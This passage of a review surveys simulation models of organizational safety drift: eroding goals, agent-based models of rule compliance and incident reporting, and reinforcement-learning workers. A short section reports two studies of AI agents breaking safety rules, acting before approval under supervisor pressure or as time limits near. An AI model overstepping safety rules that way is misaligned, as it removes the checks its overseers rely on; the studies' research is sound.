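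Bhardwaj and Akkermans raised and lowered the constants by 10% and found that only about a dozen changed the disaster much. The disaster still happened in all 24 runs for the top twelve, though its timing and size varied.

This does not mean that the disaster is inevitable. A change of 10% is small for a quantity such as "normal cooperation", which nobody has measured. Several of the top twelve are also upper limits, such as perfect safety, that no policy could raise. Larger changes had more effect:

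| Change to the base case | Result over the simulated ten years |
|---|---|
| Normal cooperation cut from 0.5 to 0.3 or lower | No disaster |
| Whistleblowing starts at a gap of 0.56 instead of 0.72 | No disaster, but six bursts of whistleblowing |
| Guidelines have twice the effect on industry standards | No disaster, but capacity ends at 0.45 and likelihood at 0.43 |
| Trust responds 50% more strongly to perceived risk | A later but larger disaster |
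| Initial safety raised from 0.7 to 1.0 | Slower drift, but still a disaster |

The simulation covers only ten years, and in the run with more effective guidelines, likelihood was just 0.02 below capacity when it stopped. Even very low cooperation may only delay the disaster. If nobody ever blew the whistle, the gap and likelihood in the equations would both eventually reach about 0.90. With normal cooperation at 0.1, capacity would fall to about 0.88, so a disaster would still occur.

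The model also cannot be used to find the best level of cooperation, which Bhardwaj and Akkermans hope to keep within a "Goldilocks range". In these equations, cooperation only reduces capacity, so less cooperation is always safer. This may not be true of real regulators, because the model leaves out possible benefits of cooperation, such as operators reporting problems sooner when they trust their regulator.

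Bhardwaj and Akkermans chose the constants so that the model would behave like known cases, particularly an Alaska Airlines disaster, and set the whistleblowing threshold specifically for this purpose. As with the first Columbia model, the match with history is therefore not a test, and other sets of constants might match it equally well. Richardson, an emeritus professor at the University at Albany, warns that some of the classic tests for building confidence in system dynamics models work poorly when modellers have not rigorously fitted the models to data.

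The equations are still useful for working out what a theory implies. Anyone who believes that quiet years cause drift can see that the drift equation here implies the opposite, and can propose a different one.

### A margin that moves

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* (Morrison and Wears, 2022) turns Rasmussen's diagram into a system dynamics model in which the perceived boundary, the line that people treat as the edge of safe work, can move. The confidence trap has no equivalent of this boundary.

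The simplified diagram has one vertical axis, along which the organization's operating point moves. Higher positions are safer. Pressure for safety pushes the point up, and pressure for efficiency, which here includes workload, pushes it down. The safety margin is a line somewhere above the real boundary. An excursion, which is a temporary drop in safety, can take the point below this margin without causing an accident.

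People then conclude that the margin was too cautious and lower it. The lower margin creates less pressure for safety, so the operating point sinks and the next excursion goes deeper. This is a reinforcing loop. The efficiency boundary moves in the same way. When the organization works at a lower point without an accident, it comes to expect that level of efficiency, and the pressure for efficiency grows.

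An example with invented numbers shows why this is dangerous. Suppose the real boundary is at 20 and the margin is at 40. A crew occasionally goes 6 points below the margin, and each time this causes no accident, the margin moves down by half that distance, or 3 points. The first excursion reaches 34. The margin is now 37, so the next reaches 31. The fifth reaches 22, and the sixth reaches 19 and causes an accident, although the crew went no further below the margin than it had the first time.

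Morrison and Wears found that their simulations reproduced the behavior Rasmussen described, including the tendency to operate very close to the boundary. This supports the logic of the diagram by showing that the pressures he named are enough to produce the migration. The result is not evidence of how fast real organizations move toward the boundary.

Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance*, adapted the model to shipping companies, where managers ashore make decisions about crews at sea. They separated workload from efficiency again. For example, a company may save money by sailing without a third mate, which leaves the remaining officers with more work and less rest. The crew then finds shortcuts, often without telling the managers.

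Nizar and colleagues compared managers who see only part of these excursions with managers who see all of them. Across 100 runs of each version, the poorly informed managers averaged 8.56 accidents over ten simulated years and the well-informed ones averaged 4.99. It is plausible that better information reduces accidents, but the size of the reduction depends on the modellers' assumptions, because all the quantities are theoretical and have no units.

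It is hard to find units for such a model. Krasnovsky (2026) explains the problem for software in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*. Many useful software measurements are shares of a whole, such as the share of effort spent on each kind of work. When one share rises, others must fall, so a standard anomaly detector can flag a safe trade-off as growing risk. Software also changes so often that a monitoring scheme can go out of date before the rare event it is meant to predict occurs.

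### Goals that erode

The moving margin is an example of a pattern that system dynamics modellers call eroding goals. An organization that falls short of a goal can improve its performance or lower the goal, and lowering the goal is usually quicker.

Like the sliding inspection threshold, an eroding standard *G* moves toward what people are used to, here actual performance *X*:

dG/dt = (X − G)/τ

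where τ is the time that the standard takes to adjust. It has the same form as the equation for perceived risk in the plant example. There, a belief followed the facts, which is what a belief should do. Here, a standard follows the facts, so it gradually stops being a standard.

MIT OpenCourseWare has an exercise about a runner who wants to run three miles a day but can manage only one, and plans to close the gap over two weeks. If the goal stays at three miles, the runner approaches it. If the goal also falls toward the runner's ability at the same rate, the two meet at two miles, and the runner reaches a goal that is a mile short of the original.

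A runner whose ability only improves will at least end up better off. Safety also faces steady pressure in the other direction. Suppose a plant aims to complete 90% of its inspections on time, and currently does. The workload pushes performance down by 1 point a month, and managers close a sixth of any gap each month:

dX/dt = (G − X)/6 − 1

Compare a plant whose standard stays at 90 with one whose standard follows performance, with τ at 12 months:

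| | Standard | Performance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard, after one year | 90.0 | 84.8 | 5.2 |
| Fixed standard, after five years | 90.0 | 84.0 | 6.0 |
| Eroding standard, after one year | 87.3 | 83.5 | 3.8 |
| Eroding standard, after five years | 71.3 | 67.3 | 4.0 |

After a year, the two plants perform almost equally well. Performance at the plant with the fixed standard then levels off at 84, where the managers' efforts exactly offset the pressure. Performance at the plant with the eroding standard keeps falling by about 4 points a year for as long as the equations hold.

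The gap is misleading because the deteriorating plant is always closer to its own standard than the stable one is. A head office that ranked plants by how nearly they met their targets would reward the deteriorating plant. Only someone who remembered the original 90 would see the drift.

Partly anchoring the standard to its original value is enough to stop the fall. If the standard moves toward a point halfway between current performance and the original 90, it settles at 84 and performance settles at 78. Performance is worse than with a fixed standard, but it is stable.

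Under this equation, a plant that improved would raise its standard as readily as a plant that got worse would lower it. Real organizations may not adjust equally in both directions. Yasarcan and Barlas (2007), in *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, point out that a goal can erode after persistent failure and rise when success builds confidence. They describe earlier models of goal erosion as limited and linear, and their own model adds, among other things, a cap on how fast an organization can improve.

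Lowering a standard is sometimes justified, for example when an inspection rule is stricter than it needs to be or the equipment has become more reliable. The Systems Thinker's *Drifting Goals* argues that keeping a goal for its own sake is as misguided as changing it at every whim. It also warns that legitimate adjustments are hard to tell from drift, because people can easily present any reduction as a needed correction. The equation doesn't separate the two cases either, since *G* follows *X* whether *X* fell due to a better method or a staff shortage.

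### The safety archetypes

Marais and Leveson made eroding safety one of their archetypes, which are small diagrams of patterns that often precede accidents. They had spent a lot of time working out which variables mattered while modelling the Walkerton water outbreak, and ready-made patterns would give modellers a starting point.

*A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (Marais, 2005) describes the erosion of safety goals as a competition between two balancing loops. In one, a gap between the goal and actual safety leads to improvement efforts, which take time to work. In the other, the gap creates pressure to lower the goal. Lowering the goal narrows the gap, which weakens the improvement efforts.

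Safety programs are especially vulnerable to this because their costs are immediate and their benefits are slow and hard to see. An organization can also keep its stated goal but effectively lower it by repeatedly postponing the deadline. Marais and Leveson add a reinforcing loop, in which each reduction makes people more relaxed about the next one. In the plant example, τ would get shorter. If it fell from 12 months to 6, performance would eventually fall by 6 points a year instead of 4.

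As a remedy, they suggest absolute goals, preferably from outside the organization, such as government minimum standards for nuclear power. Marais notes that these work only if the organization follows them, by choice or because inspections and penalties force it to. They are also only as good as the body that maintains them, and in the confidence trap the outside standard, *I*, falls too.

Their example of a program that failed to last is NASA's reorganization after the Challenger accident, which created a new safety office and put an associate administrator in charge of safety. Many of the same weaknesses were evident seventeen years later, after the Columbia accident.

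In another archetype, the measurement of safety becomes unreliable. A company rewards the workers who report the fewest incidents, hoping to make them more careful. Instead, the workers report fewer of the incidents that happen, and managers believe that safety has improved. Marais and Leveson cite a study of the California construction industry that found this effect. Incentives can change reporting strongly: when the Federal Aviation Administration gave pilots immunity for reporting near-collisions, the number of reports tripled, and when it withdrew the immunity, they fell to a sixth. In the equation for an eroding goal, *X* would then have to be reported performance. Managers can tighten the standard as reports improve, even while the work becomes less safe.

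Fixes can also backfire. A plant with frequent breakdowns may write more detailed maintenance procedures and supervise workers more closely. This can reduce errors in a particular task, but skilled workers may take it as a sign of mistrust. Some stop solving problems for themselves, and others leave. Breakdowns continue, so managers write still more procedures.

Standards can also alternate between strict and loose. Marais describes two errors an organization can make in deciding whether to launch a spacecraft: launching when it should not, and waiting when it could safely have launched. Waiting can mean losing an opportunity, as when NASA missed a launch date and lost its chance to study Halley's comet for at least 76 years. As missed opportunities accumulate, the organization becomes more willing to launch, until an accident makes it cautious again. During the Apollo program, NASA expected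 engineers to prove that a launch was safe, but by the time of each shuttle accident they had to prove that it was unsafe.

Marais also suggests moving a standard deliberately. When incidents become rare, an organization can investigate less serious events than before to keep people alert and in practice. The threshold for investigation moves with performance, as an eroding goal does, but it becomes stricter with each improvement.

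The archetypes are diagrams without equations, so they show the direction of each effect but not its strength or speed. If τ in the plant example were 100 years instead of one, the diagram would be the same, but performance would eventually fall by only about 0.06 points a year. An investigator who recognizes the pattern in an organization knows where to look, but still has to find out whether the erosion is fast enough to matter.

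### Who chooses where the goal goes

One target in the confidence trap moves by formula, as an eroding standard does (case 2 in the earlier list). The capacity that the regulator and operator want, *C\**, falls as trust grows. But society's underlying goals for safety and productivity stay at 1, which limits how far *C\** can fall. If cooperation stayed at 0.5, capacity would settle at 0.5.

Suppose society also got used to whatever capacity existed, so that its safety goal always equalled *C*. The desired capacity would then be half of the current capacity, however low that already was, and the equation would become

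dC/dt = (0.5C − C)/24 = −C/48

Capacity would halve about every 33 months and keep falling toward zero. In the published model, a single constant therefore determines whether the decline stops.

Making that constant a stock would let the goal move, but only toward the quantity named in its equation. Society's goal would follow capacity however long the simulation ran, and the modeller would have to rewrite the equation to make it follow something else, such as the number of public complaints.

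## Agent-based models of rule-breaking and safety reporting

In the confidence trap, a single number describes how safely the operator works, so the model can't show some workers drifting faster than others. In an agent-based model, each worker weighs the effort of following a rule, the pressure to finish, their own habits and what their colleagues do. When one worker gets away with a shortcut, colleagues who saw it have a reason to take it too, so the group's norm can shift without anyone deciding to change it.

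The only agent-based model in the 2015 survey by Hettinger and colleagues was Sharpanskykh and Stroeve's *An agent-based approach for structured modeling, analysis and improvement of safety culture* (2011), about air traffic controllers. Agent-based modelling is most useful where people influence one another, and it is not always worth the effort. Another model in the survey concerned farm workers in Colombia who sprayed pesticides without proper protective equipment. Its modellers gave the farmers different attributes but stayed with system dynamics because the farmers hardly influenced one another.

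### One worker's decision

*An agent-based model to study compliance with safety regulations* (Sharpanskykh and Haest, 2016) examines a check that airline ground crews make when an aircraft arrives. A worker looks over the parking stand for loose objects that could damage an engine or injure someone. The check takes two or three minutes, and audits showed that crews often skipped it. The company had hoped workers would change their behavior after seeing the audit results, but the number of safety incidents did not fall.

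Other researchers had proposed a remedy, based on STAMP, that relied on tighter control by management. Sharpanskykh and Haest doubted that its effects would last, because people often stop complying when the control stops, so they modelled the workers' motivation.

Each simulated team has four workers and a leader, with a sector manager above them. Before each arrival, a worker compares doing the check with skipping it. The decision rule comes from the psychologist Victor Vroom's expectancy theory, which gives each option a motivational force:

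F = Σ E × (Σ V × I)

- *E*, the expectancy, is how likely the worker thinks a certain outcome is, from 0 to 1.
- *I*, the instrumentality, is how far that outcome helps or harms one of the worker's goals, from −1 to 1.
- *V*, the valence, is how much the worker cares about that goal.

The worker then does the check with probability

(F<sub>max</sub> + F<sub>1</sub>) / (2F<sub>max</sub> + F<sub>1</sub> + F<sub>2</sub>)

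where F<sub>1</sub> is the force for checking, F<sub>2</sub> is the force for skipping, and F<sub>max</sub> is a constant that compensates for negative values.

An example with invented numbers and only two goals, punctuality and avoiding damage, shows how the terms combine:

| Option | Outcome | E | I | V | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Takes extra time | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.12 |
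| Check | Prevents damage | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Skip | Saves time | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Skip | Leads to damage | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.18 |

The force for checking is 0.06 and the force for skipping is −0.06. If F<sub>max</sub> is 0.3, the worker does the check 60% of the time.

If managers start praising fast work and the valence of punctuality rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the two forces become equal and compliance falls to 50%.

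Experience can have a similar effect even if the worker's values stay the same. Suppose punctuality stays at 0.6, but the worker skips the check many times and never sees any damage. The belief that skipping leads to damage falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and compliance falls to 48%. The worker cares about damage as much as before but no longer expects it. If both changes happen together, compliance falls to 40%. (These percentages depend on F<sub>max</sub>, and a larger constant would bring them all closer to 50%.)

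The full model also includes injuries, acceptance by teammates and managers, and freedom at work. Ethnographers spent a year at the company observing crews, interviewing them and giving them questionnaires, and Sharpanskykh and Haest used the results to set ranges for the model's parameters. Being good at the job, which largely meant being on time, got a valence of 0.6 to 0.8, while personal safety got 0.2 to 0.4. Within the need to belong, acceptance by teammates had a weight of 0.8 to 1, and acceptance by managers 0 to 0.2.

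The researchers also found a team norm of skipping the required check when the crew arrived late and the aircraft was already waiting. Crew members told off anyone who did the check anyway.

Simulated workers also learn from each other once a day, when each worker's beliefs move toward those of their teammates. The shift is larger if the listener is open and the speaker is expressive. In one simulated team, two expressive risk-takers weakened the other two workers' belief that the check prevents damage, and a quiet team leader had too little influence to stop them.

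Habit slows this learning. As workers repeat a routine, their openness declines toward a minimum, and the gap between the two halves about every 46 working days. A change in procedure restores their openness, and they reconsider the options. In this model, colleagues and managers therefore have the most influence, good or bad, in the weeks after a new procedure is introduced.

### Compliance under changing supervision

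Sharpanskykh and Haest simulated 200 working days in three periods. At first, a worker who broke the rule had a 5% chance of a reprimand from the team leader and the same chance of one from the sector manager. For the next eight weeks, these chances rose to 33% and 11%, and managers talked much more about safety. Then control gradually loosened again.

In the simulation, motivation to do the check rose when control tightened and fell again when it loosened. The company's audits showed a similar pattern over four quarters, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the audit results and 3,000 simulation runs. This is modest support, since the lack of a significant difference does not establish a close match.

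To see which assumptions mattered, the researchers varied all the parameters together and scored each from 0 to 1 by how clearly it separated runs with low motivation from the rest. Belief in how well the check prevents damage scored highest, at 0.6, followed by the perceived harm to punctuality from the extra minutes, at 0.25. Managers' reprimands mattered little, so the researchers recommended explaining why the check is necessary instead of just repeating the instruction.

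The result for reprimands partly reflects the company Sharpanskykh and Haest studied, where reprimands were rare and mild. When they allowed a much wider range of attitudes, reprimands from teammates and team leaders became important. Even then, they expected reprimands to have only a short-term effect.

### Reporting incidents

Whether workers report problems also depends on motivation. Sharpanskykh and Stroeve modelled air traffic controllers, who must report events such as runway incursions or aircraft getting too close to each other. They criticized the NASA models for giving a whole organization one value for something as personal as fear of reporting.

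The agents include controllers, supervisors and safety investigators. A controller who observes an incident calculates the force for reporting it and the force for staying silent. Both depend on possible reprimands, the attitudes of teammates and managers, and whether earlier reports led to any improvement. If investigators never respond, a controller can learn that reporting is pointless.

The force formula is the same as in the ground crew model, but a controller always chooses the option with the greater force, so individual behavior changes more abruptly. With the invented numbers above, a worker following this rule would do every check while the valence of punctuality was below 0.9 and skip them all once it was higher.

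The model's inputs came from part of a safety culture survey, published measures of national culture, incident frequencies in a 2007 safety report, and the organization itself. Sharpanskykh and Stroeve ran the model 3,000 times, simulating three years in each run. On average, controllers in the model reported 74% of the incidents they observed.

The researchers then compared the model's results with answers to other questions in the survey. They classed each indicator of safety culture as low, medium or high, and the model's results matched the survey on six of the seven. The exception was the supervisors' commitment to safety, which was medium in the model and low in the survey. However, all seven indicators were medium in the model, so someone who knew nothing about the organization could have matched the survey equally well by guessing "medium" every time.

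The sensitivity analysis reveals more about the model's assumptions. The number of controllers had the most influence on the indicators that needed improvement, followed by supervisors' management skills and the number of safety investigators. Formal support for confidential reporting scored zero, although the researchers had identified distrust of confidentiality as one of the issues at the start.

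All these indicators are three-year averages, so they estimate how well the organization reports incidents but not whether its reporting is getting better or worse.

### Nine years at an aircraft maintenance company

Passenier, Mols and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling safety culture as a socially emergent phenomenon*, simulated change over a longer period. They started from Atak and Kingma's case study of an aircraft maintenance company between 2001 and 2009, and supplemented it with interviews and field reports. Atak had studied the company as an insider.

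After a takeover in 2001, the company had 35 workers, including 20 technicians who had worked there before. When managers pushed these technicians to work faster, they resisted by following every safety procedure exactly. From 2004 the company grew quickly, reaching 260 employees by 2008, and the original technicians gradually left. The newer technicians worked overtime and sometimes double shifts, and there were some close calls. Then a new technical director aligned the safety and production goals.

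The model has four kinds of agent: old-guard technicians, new technicians, maintenance managers and the safety department. Each technician has a safety effort and a performance effort, both between 0 and 1. Instead of comparing options, technicians move toward what others ask of them. For safety effort *s*, the equation is

ds/dt = αγ(d − s)

where *d* is the level that the safety department demands, γ (gamma) is the department's influence over the technician, and α (alpha) is the rate at which the technician responds. Performance effort follows the managers' demands in the same way. Technicians also move toward their colleagues' levels of effort. Once performance effort passes about 0.7, the greatest possible safety effort falls steeply, because people working that fast have to skip steps.

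During the growth years, managers influenced technicians much more than the safety department did. At the middle of the published ranges, αγ is 0.74 for the managers and 0.08 for the safety department. The managers also influenced technicians more often, every ten minutes compared with five times a shift for the safety department.

Across 100 runs, safety effort was fairly high in the early years but varied between technicians. It then fell to about 0.25, although the safety department demanded 0.8 throughout the growth period. In the final phase it recovered to about 0.6. In a run that Passenier and colleagues describe in detail, the fall came when only two of the old guard remained. They call the earlier commitment superficial because the old guard had been using safety rules as a defense against the managers. An inspector could not have told from the careful work alone how easily it could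 disappear.

They also tried three changes to the model:

- With a weaker and less resistant old guard, safety effort was lower in the early years.
- With a much more influential safety department from the start, but the same production demands, safety effort improved only a little.
- With technicians assigned to shifts at random, safety effort was slightly higher in the first two phases.

The recovery in the original model combined several changes. Managers demanded less work, and the safety department gained influence but lowered its own demand from 0.8 to 0.7. Safety effort rose despite the lower official standard because technicians now had time to meet it.

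The model shows how technicians respond to pressure better than it explains where the pressure comes from. Passenier and colleagues used the case study to set the demands and each group's influence separately for each phase. They acknowledge that the model hard-codes some influences that change on their own in real organizations. The model also leaves out incidents, which might have led the real company to take safety more seriously.

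### Near misses and the burden of proof

People can also treat a near miss as evidence that their routines work. Shimazoe and Burton's *Justification shift and uncertainty* (2013) presents an agent-based model of this, built from theories of organization and the Challenger accident. In a justification shift, experts underestimate the risk that a near miss reveals and overestimate the reliability of the existing routine. Anyone who wants to change the routine then has to prove the routine is dangerous, much as Marais described at NASA.

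In the simulations, uncertainty made no difference to how often the shift happened or how strong it was, although one might expect it to make the shift more common because doubtful data make a danger harder to prove. If real organizations behave the same way, collecting better data will not by itself get experts to take near misses seriously. But a simulation can also produce a null result because its rules give uncertainty little influence, so the result needs a test in real organizations. The result also concerns how people judge near misses, not how quickly an organization approaches an accident.

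### Construction crews

Hybrid models try to include both individual choices and pressures that affect everyone. Liang, Lin and Zhang (2018), in *Understanding the Social Contagion Effect of Safety Violations within a Construction Crew*, modeled workers and managers as agents and site-wide conditions with system dynamics. An earlier hybrid by Nasirzadeh and colleagues focused on how contractors influence one another.

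The simulated site has 100 workers in five crews, with five managers. It consists of one-meter squares, each with a workload and a hazard level from 0 to 200. Sometimes an obstacle, such as missing equipment, makes a rule hard to follow and the worker breaks it, which the researchers call a situational violation. Otherwise, the worker breaks the rule only if the hazard is below the level he or she accepts. This is a routine violation. Breaking a rule speeds up the work by 20%.

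The accepted hazard, *A*, changes as workers watch their crew and their managers:

T = wC + (1 − w)M

new A = (1 − p) × old A + pT

*C* is the hazard that the crew seems to tolerate, based on about 28 days of memory, and *M* is the hazard that managers tolerate. *T* combines the two. The weight *w* is higher for workers with mixed feelings about the rules. *p* is how readily a worker follows others.

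Suppose a worker accepts a hazard of 60, the crew seems to tolerate 90, and managers tolerate 50. If *w* and *p* are both 0.5, then *T* is 70 and the worker's accepted hazard rises to 65. The worker now takes a shortcut in a square with a hazard of 63, where they would have followed the rules before. A near miss lowers the accepted hazard by 5, and an accident lowers it by 50.

The system dynamics part links these choices to conditions across the site. When production falls behind, pressure grows and *w* rises, so workers pay more attention to their crew and less to the official standard. When accidents increase, managers become stricter. Liang and colleagues based the calculation of *w* partly on an earlier empirical study, *The Impact of Coworkers' Safety Violations on an Individual Worker*, which found evidence that coworkers' violations encourage individuals to break rules too.

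In the base case, each worker committed an average of 0.32 violations per day. Liang and colleagues compared this with two studies in which about a third of construction workers did not follow safety rules. The numbers are similar but measure different things, because one worker can commit several violations. The accident rate averaged 3.16 per 100 workers, close to the 3.2 in US statistics for 2016. But the reported standard error of the accident rate was 2.14, so such a close match is partly luck.

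The researchers then compared 16 combinations of policies and conditions on sites with low, medium and high hazards. Strict management before any accident happened reduced violations the most on all three kinds of site. The tendency to follow coworkers mattered most at medium hazard, where its standardized effect on routine violations was 88, compared with 25 at low hazard and 23 at high hazard. Coworkers have less influence at the extremes because workers take shortcuts anyway when nearly every square looks safe, and few take them when nearly every square looks dangerous.

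Under these equations, risky behavior can spread through a crew, but the crew's standard cannot easily keep slipping. Workers choose to break a rule only where the hazard is below what they already accept, and the average used to calculate *C* counts tasks done by the rules as zero. Routine violations can therefore make cautious workers bolder, but they cannot do the same to the boldest worker. That worker would accept more risk only if managers tolerated more than the worker does, or if obstacles caused violations in more dangerous places. The moving margin of Morrison and Wears has no such limit, because every harmless excursion lowers it further.

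### AI agents as workers

*Workerville* (2026) replaces the simulated worker with an AI agent, so no modeller has to write the worker's decision rule. The task and its risks stay the same, while three features of the organization can each be positive, neutral or negative, giving 27 combinations. One feature is the supervisor, who may insist on approvals or push the worker to act before getting them. Another is the worker's long-term memory, which may record cases where caution turned out well, or resentment and precedents for acting before approval. The experimenters assign these conditions, so the design compares different organizations rather than following one as it drifts.

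*Agentic Pressure* (2026) gives a formula for when an AI agent breaks a safety rule. Pressure grows toward infinity as the agent nears its time or step limit, and the agent breaks the rule once the pressure exceeds a fixed safety penalty. An agent that gets close enough to the limit will therefore break the rule, however large the penalty. This result follows from the chosen formula, so it does not show how often real agents behave this way. The paper calls the process safety drift, but it can happen within a single task, whereas an organization may drift for years.

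### Movement over time

Only two of the models of human workers described here have published results that follow safety behavior as it changes over time:

| Model | What the results show | What the modellers set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpanskykh and Haest | Compliance rising and falling over 200 working days | When managers tighten and loosen control |
| Passenier and colleagues | Safety effort falling and recovering over nine years | Demands and influence in each phase |
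| Sharpanskykh and Stroeve | Average levels over three years | Staffing, training and management conditions |
| Liang and colleagues | Average violation and accident rates | Safety goals and how strict managers are before accidents |

The two models that show movement do not include a boundary of safe operation, so they cannot show how close the ground crews or technicians are to an accident.

The managers in both models also loosen control in a month the modellers set in advance, whereas in the confidence trap, organizations relax because of the quiet years. The construction model is closer to this because its managers react to accidents, but Liang and colleagues used it to compare policies, not to trace a crew's path toward an accident.

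### What the agents cannot change

Beliefs, habits and accepted hazards all change during these simulations. In Sharpanskykh and Stroeve's model, the importance of a goal also changes, because a need matters less once it is well satisfied. A controller who gets twice as much approval from managers as needed cares half as much about getting it. But the modellers wrote the formula for this change, just as modellers write the formula for goal erosion in system dynamics models.

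The form of the motivation function is also fixed, so a simulated ground worker always adds up the same kinds of outcomes for the same list of goals. After years of skipping the check, the worker can come to believe that it is useless, but cannot develop a new goal. If real workers came to care about their audit scores for their own sake, and did the check only when an auditor was watching, the modeller would have to add that goal by hand.

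## Simulated agents that learn under a fixed reward

Instead of writing a worker's decision rule, a modeller can write a reward and let the simulated worker learn by trial and error how to earn it. This method, called reinforcement learning, produces a policy, which links each situation to an action. The policy serves as the worker's decision rule, but the modeller does not have to know in advance what it will be.

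### How a reward becomes a policy

Q-learning is one of the simplest methods. The program keeps a table of values, Q(s, a), each of which estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. After every action, it updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the agent's new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there. The learning rate, α, sets how much the new experience counts relative to the old estimate. The discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. Both lie between 0 and 1.

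Suppose a worker can reach a storeroom by cutting across a loading bay or by walking around it. With invented numbers, the bay has a value of 2 and the walk a value of 3, so the worker usually walks. One day the worker tries the bay, gets a reward of 1 for a quick crossing, and arrives at a spot where the best next move is worth 5. If α is 0.5 and γ is 0.8, the new value of the bay is

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.8 × 5) = 3.5

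The worker now prefers to cross the bay. On the next crossing, a forklift nearly hits the worker, which the modeller has given a reward of −10. The value of crossing falls to 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × (−10 + 4) = −1.25, and the worker goes back to walking around.

Learners usually keep trying actions that look worse, because otherwise they would never find out that a dangerous bay had become safe. A worker like this could therefore show something like drift, but only if the reward includes the near miss. Crossing is rewarded on nearly every day and near misses are rare, so the worker can get back into the habit of crossing between them.

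### Shortcuts across a factory floor

*Agent Based Simulation of Workers’ Behaviours Around Hazard Areas in Manufacturing Sites* (El Raoui, Quigley and colleagues, 2023) uses Q-learning for much the same problem. The simulated factory is a grid of 400 cells with 50 workers, 50 work stations and three storage sites. Twenty of the cells are danger zones. Each worker walks to a storage site every two to three hours, and entering a danger zone on the way carries a 20% chance of an accident. An injured worker is absent for a day.

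Before the working day starts, each worker makes 100 practice trips to learn the routes. The reward for stepping into a cell is 1 divided by its distance from the storage site, and the reward for arriving is 1. The discount factor is 0.8. The learning rate is 1, so each new estimate replaces the old one.

Even such a simple reward is easy to get wrong. If distance is measured in cells and a trip ends on arrival, a worker who steps back and forth between two cells next to the storage site earns 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.8, this adds up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, while entering the site earns 1. The simulated workers do reach storage, so the program evidently avoids this problem in some way that the formula doesn't show.

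Workers who took shortcuts through danger zones saved an average of seven to nine minutes over an eight-hour day, depending on the storage site, and a few saved more than 20. El Raoui and colleagues then added an inspector and ran each inspection policy ten times for 1,000 hours. Under the strictest policy, a two-hour inspection started every two hours, so the inspector worked continuously. This policy reduced accidents by 23% and injury time by 96 hours. An employer would be paying for 1,000 hours of inspection to save 96 hours of absence, so constant inspection would have to be justified by the injuries it prevents. The researchers suggest that a more moderate policy may be best.

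They also reduced the reward that workers expected from stepping into a danger zone to 75%, 50% or 25% of its normal value. Inspections made a substantial difference only at 75%. Lowering the expected reward to 50% without any inspections prevented as many accidents as constant inspection did at 75%. This result favors changing how workers see shortcuts, although the researchers admit that this can be extremely tricky.

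The workers learn only their route. The modellers decided that the workers would be willing to take risks, and scripted them to avoid danger zones while the inspector is around. Real workers might learn the inspector's habits and cross just after a visit. The reward also has no term for injuries, so a worker who gets hurt has no reason to choose a different route afterwards. The factory can't drift, because its workers take shortcuts from the first day and their willingness to take risks never changes.

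### One learner among people who follow rules

A model of an organization that has installed one AI system needs a different arrangement, with one trained component among many simulated people who follow rules the modeller wrote. *Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations* (Rakhshandehroo and Coombs, 2025) presents ContagionRL, a simulation with this structure. It models the spread of disease, but it is useful here because the experimenters changed the learner's reward while keeping its surroundings the same.

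The learner moves around a square area with 40 other people, who move at random. Ten of them are infected at the start. Their chance of catching the disease depends on how many infected people are nearby and how close they are, while recovery and loss of immunity have fixed probabilities. At each step, the learner chooses where to move and how strictly to take precautions such as wearing a mask, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Full precautions cut the infection risk from any exposure by 80% and carry no penalty. A run ends when the learner catches the disease or after 512 steps.

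The learner's policy is a neural network because there are too many situations to list in a lookup table. Rakhshandehroo and Coombs trained it separately on five rewards, then retrained it on versions of the fifth with parts missing. In the table, *P* is the learner's chance of infection at a given step.

| Reward | Score per step while healthy | Average precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1.00 |
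| Low risk | (1 − P)² | 1.00 |
| Combined | 0.8 × (1 − P)² + 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Distance | Higher the farther away the nearest infected or susceptible person is | 0.87 |
| Potential field | 0.1 for being healthy, up to 0.2 for precautions, and up to 0.7 for moving away from others | 1.00 |
| Potential field without the precautions term | 0.1 for being healthy and up to 0.7 for moving away from others | 0.41 |

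The full potential field reward kept the learner healthy the longest. In the last row, where the reward no longer had a term for precautions, their average use fell from 1.00 to 0.41 and the learner stayed healthy for a significantly shorter time. This result is more surprising, because precautions still worked and carried no penalty, and the learner still scored points for staying healthy. The constant reward has no term for precautions either, yet the learner had learned their value under it. Rakhshandehroo and Coombs suggest that the many signals in the more complex reward obscured the weak one from survival.

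The average of 0.41 had a standard deviation of 0.47, close to the largest possible with that average (0.49), so the learner was nearly always either very careful or hardly careful at all. The figures combine three training runs, so each trained learner may have switched between the two extremes, or different runs may have produced different habits.

The reward also seemed to affect everyone else. With the potential field reward, the other 40 people had 0.89 new infections per step, compared with 1.13 when the learner acted at random. A run ends as soon as the learner is infected, which leaves it almost no time to infect anyone. Rakhshandehroo and Coombs's explanation, that a learner who avoids infection cannot pass it on, is therefore doubtful. Better learners also had longer runs, so their averages include more of the later epidemic, when the infection rate may have been different.

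In the main comparison, agents that followed a simple written rule, taking full precautions and stepping away from the nearest infected person, tended to last longer than trained agents. When the other people commuted between home and work instead of wandering, the trained agent did better than the rule, probably because it could learn their routine.

For a study of drift, the main limitation is that the other people never react to the learner. In a real organization, people would become careless because the learner is careful, and trust it more after a month without incidents.

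### The Lucas critique

People's reactions are also a problem for models without learning. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the large economic models of the time could not predict the effects of a new policy, however well they forecast the next few months. The equations in such a model summarize how people behave, and people behave partly in response to policy, so a change in policy changes the equations. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

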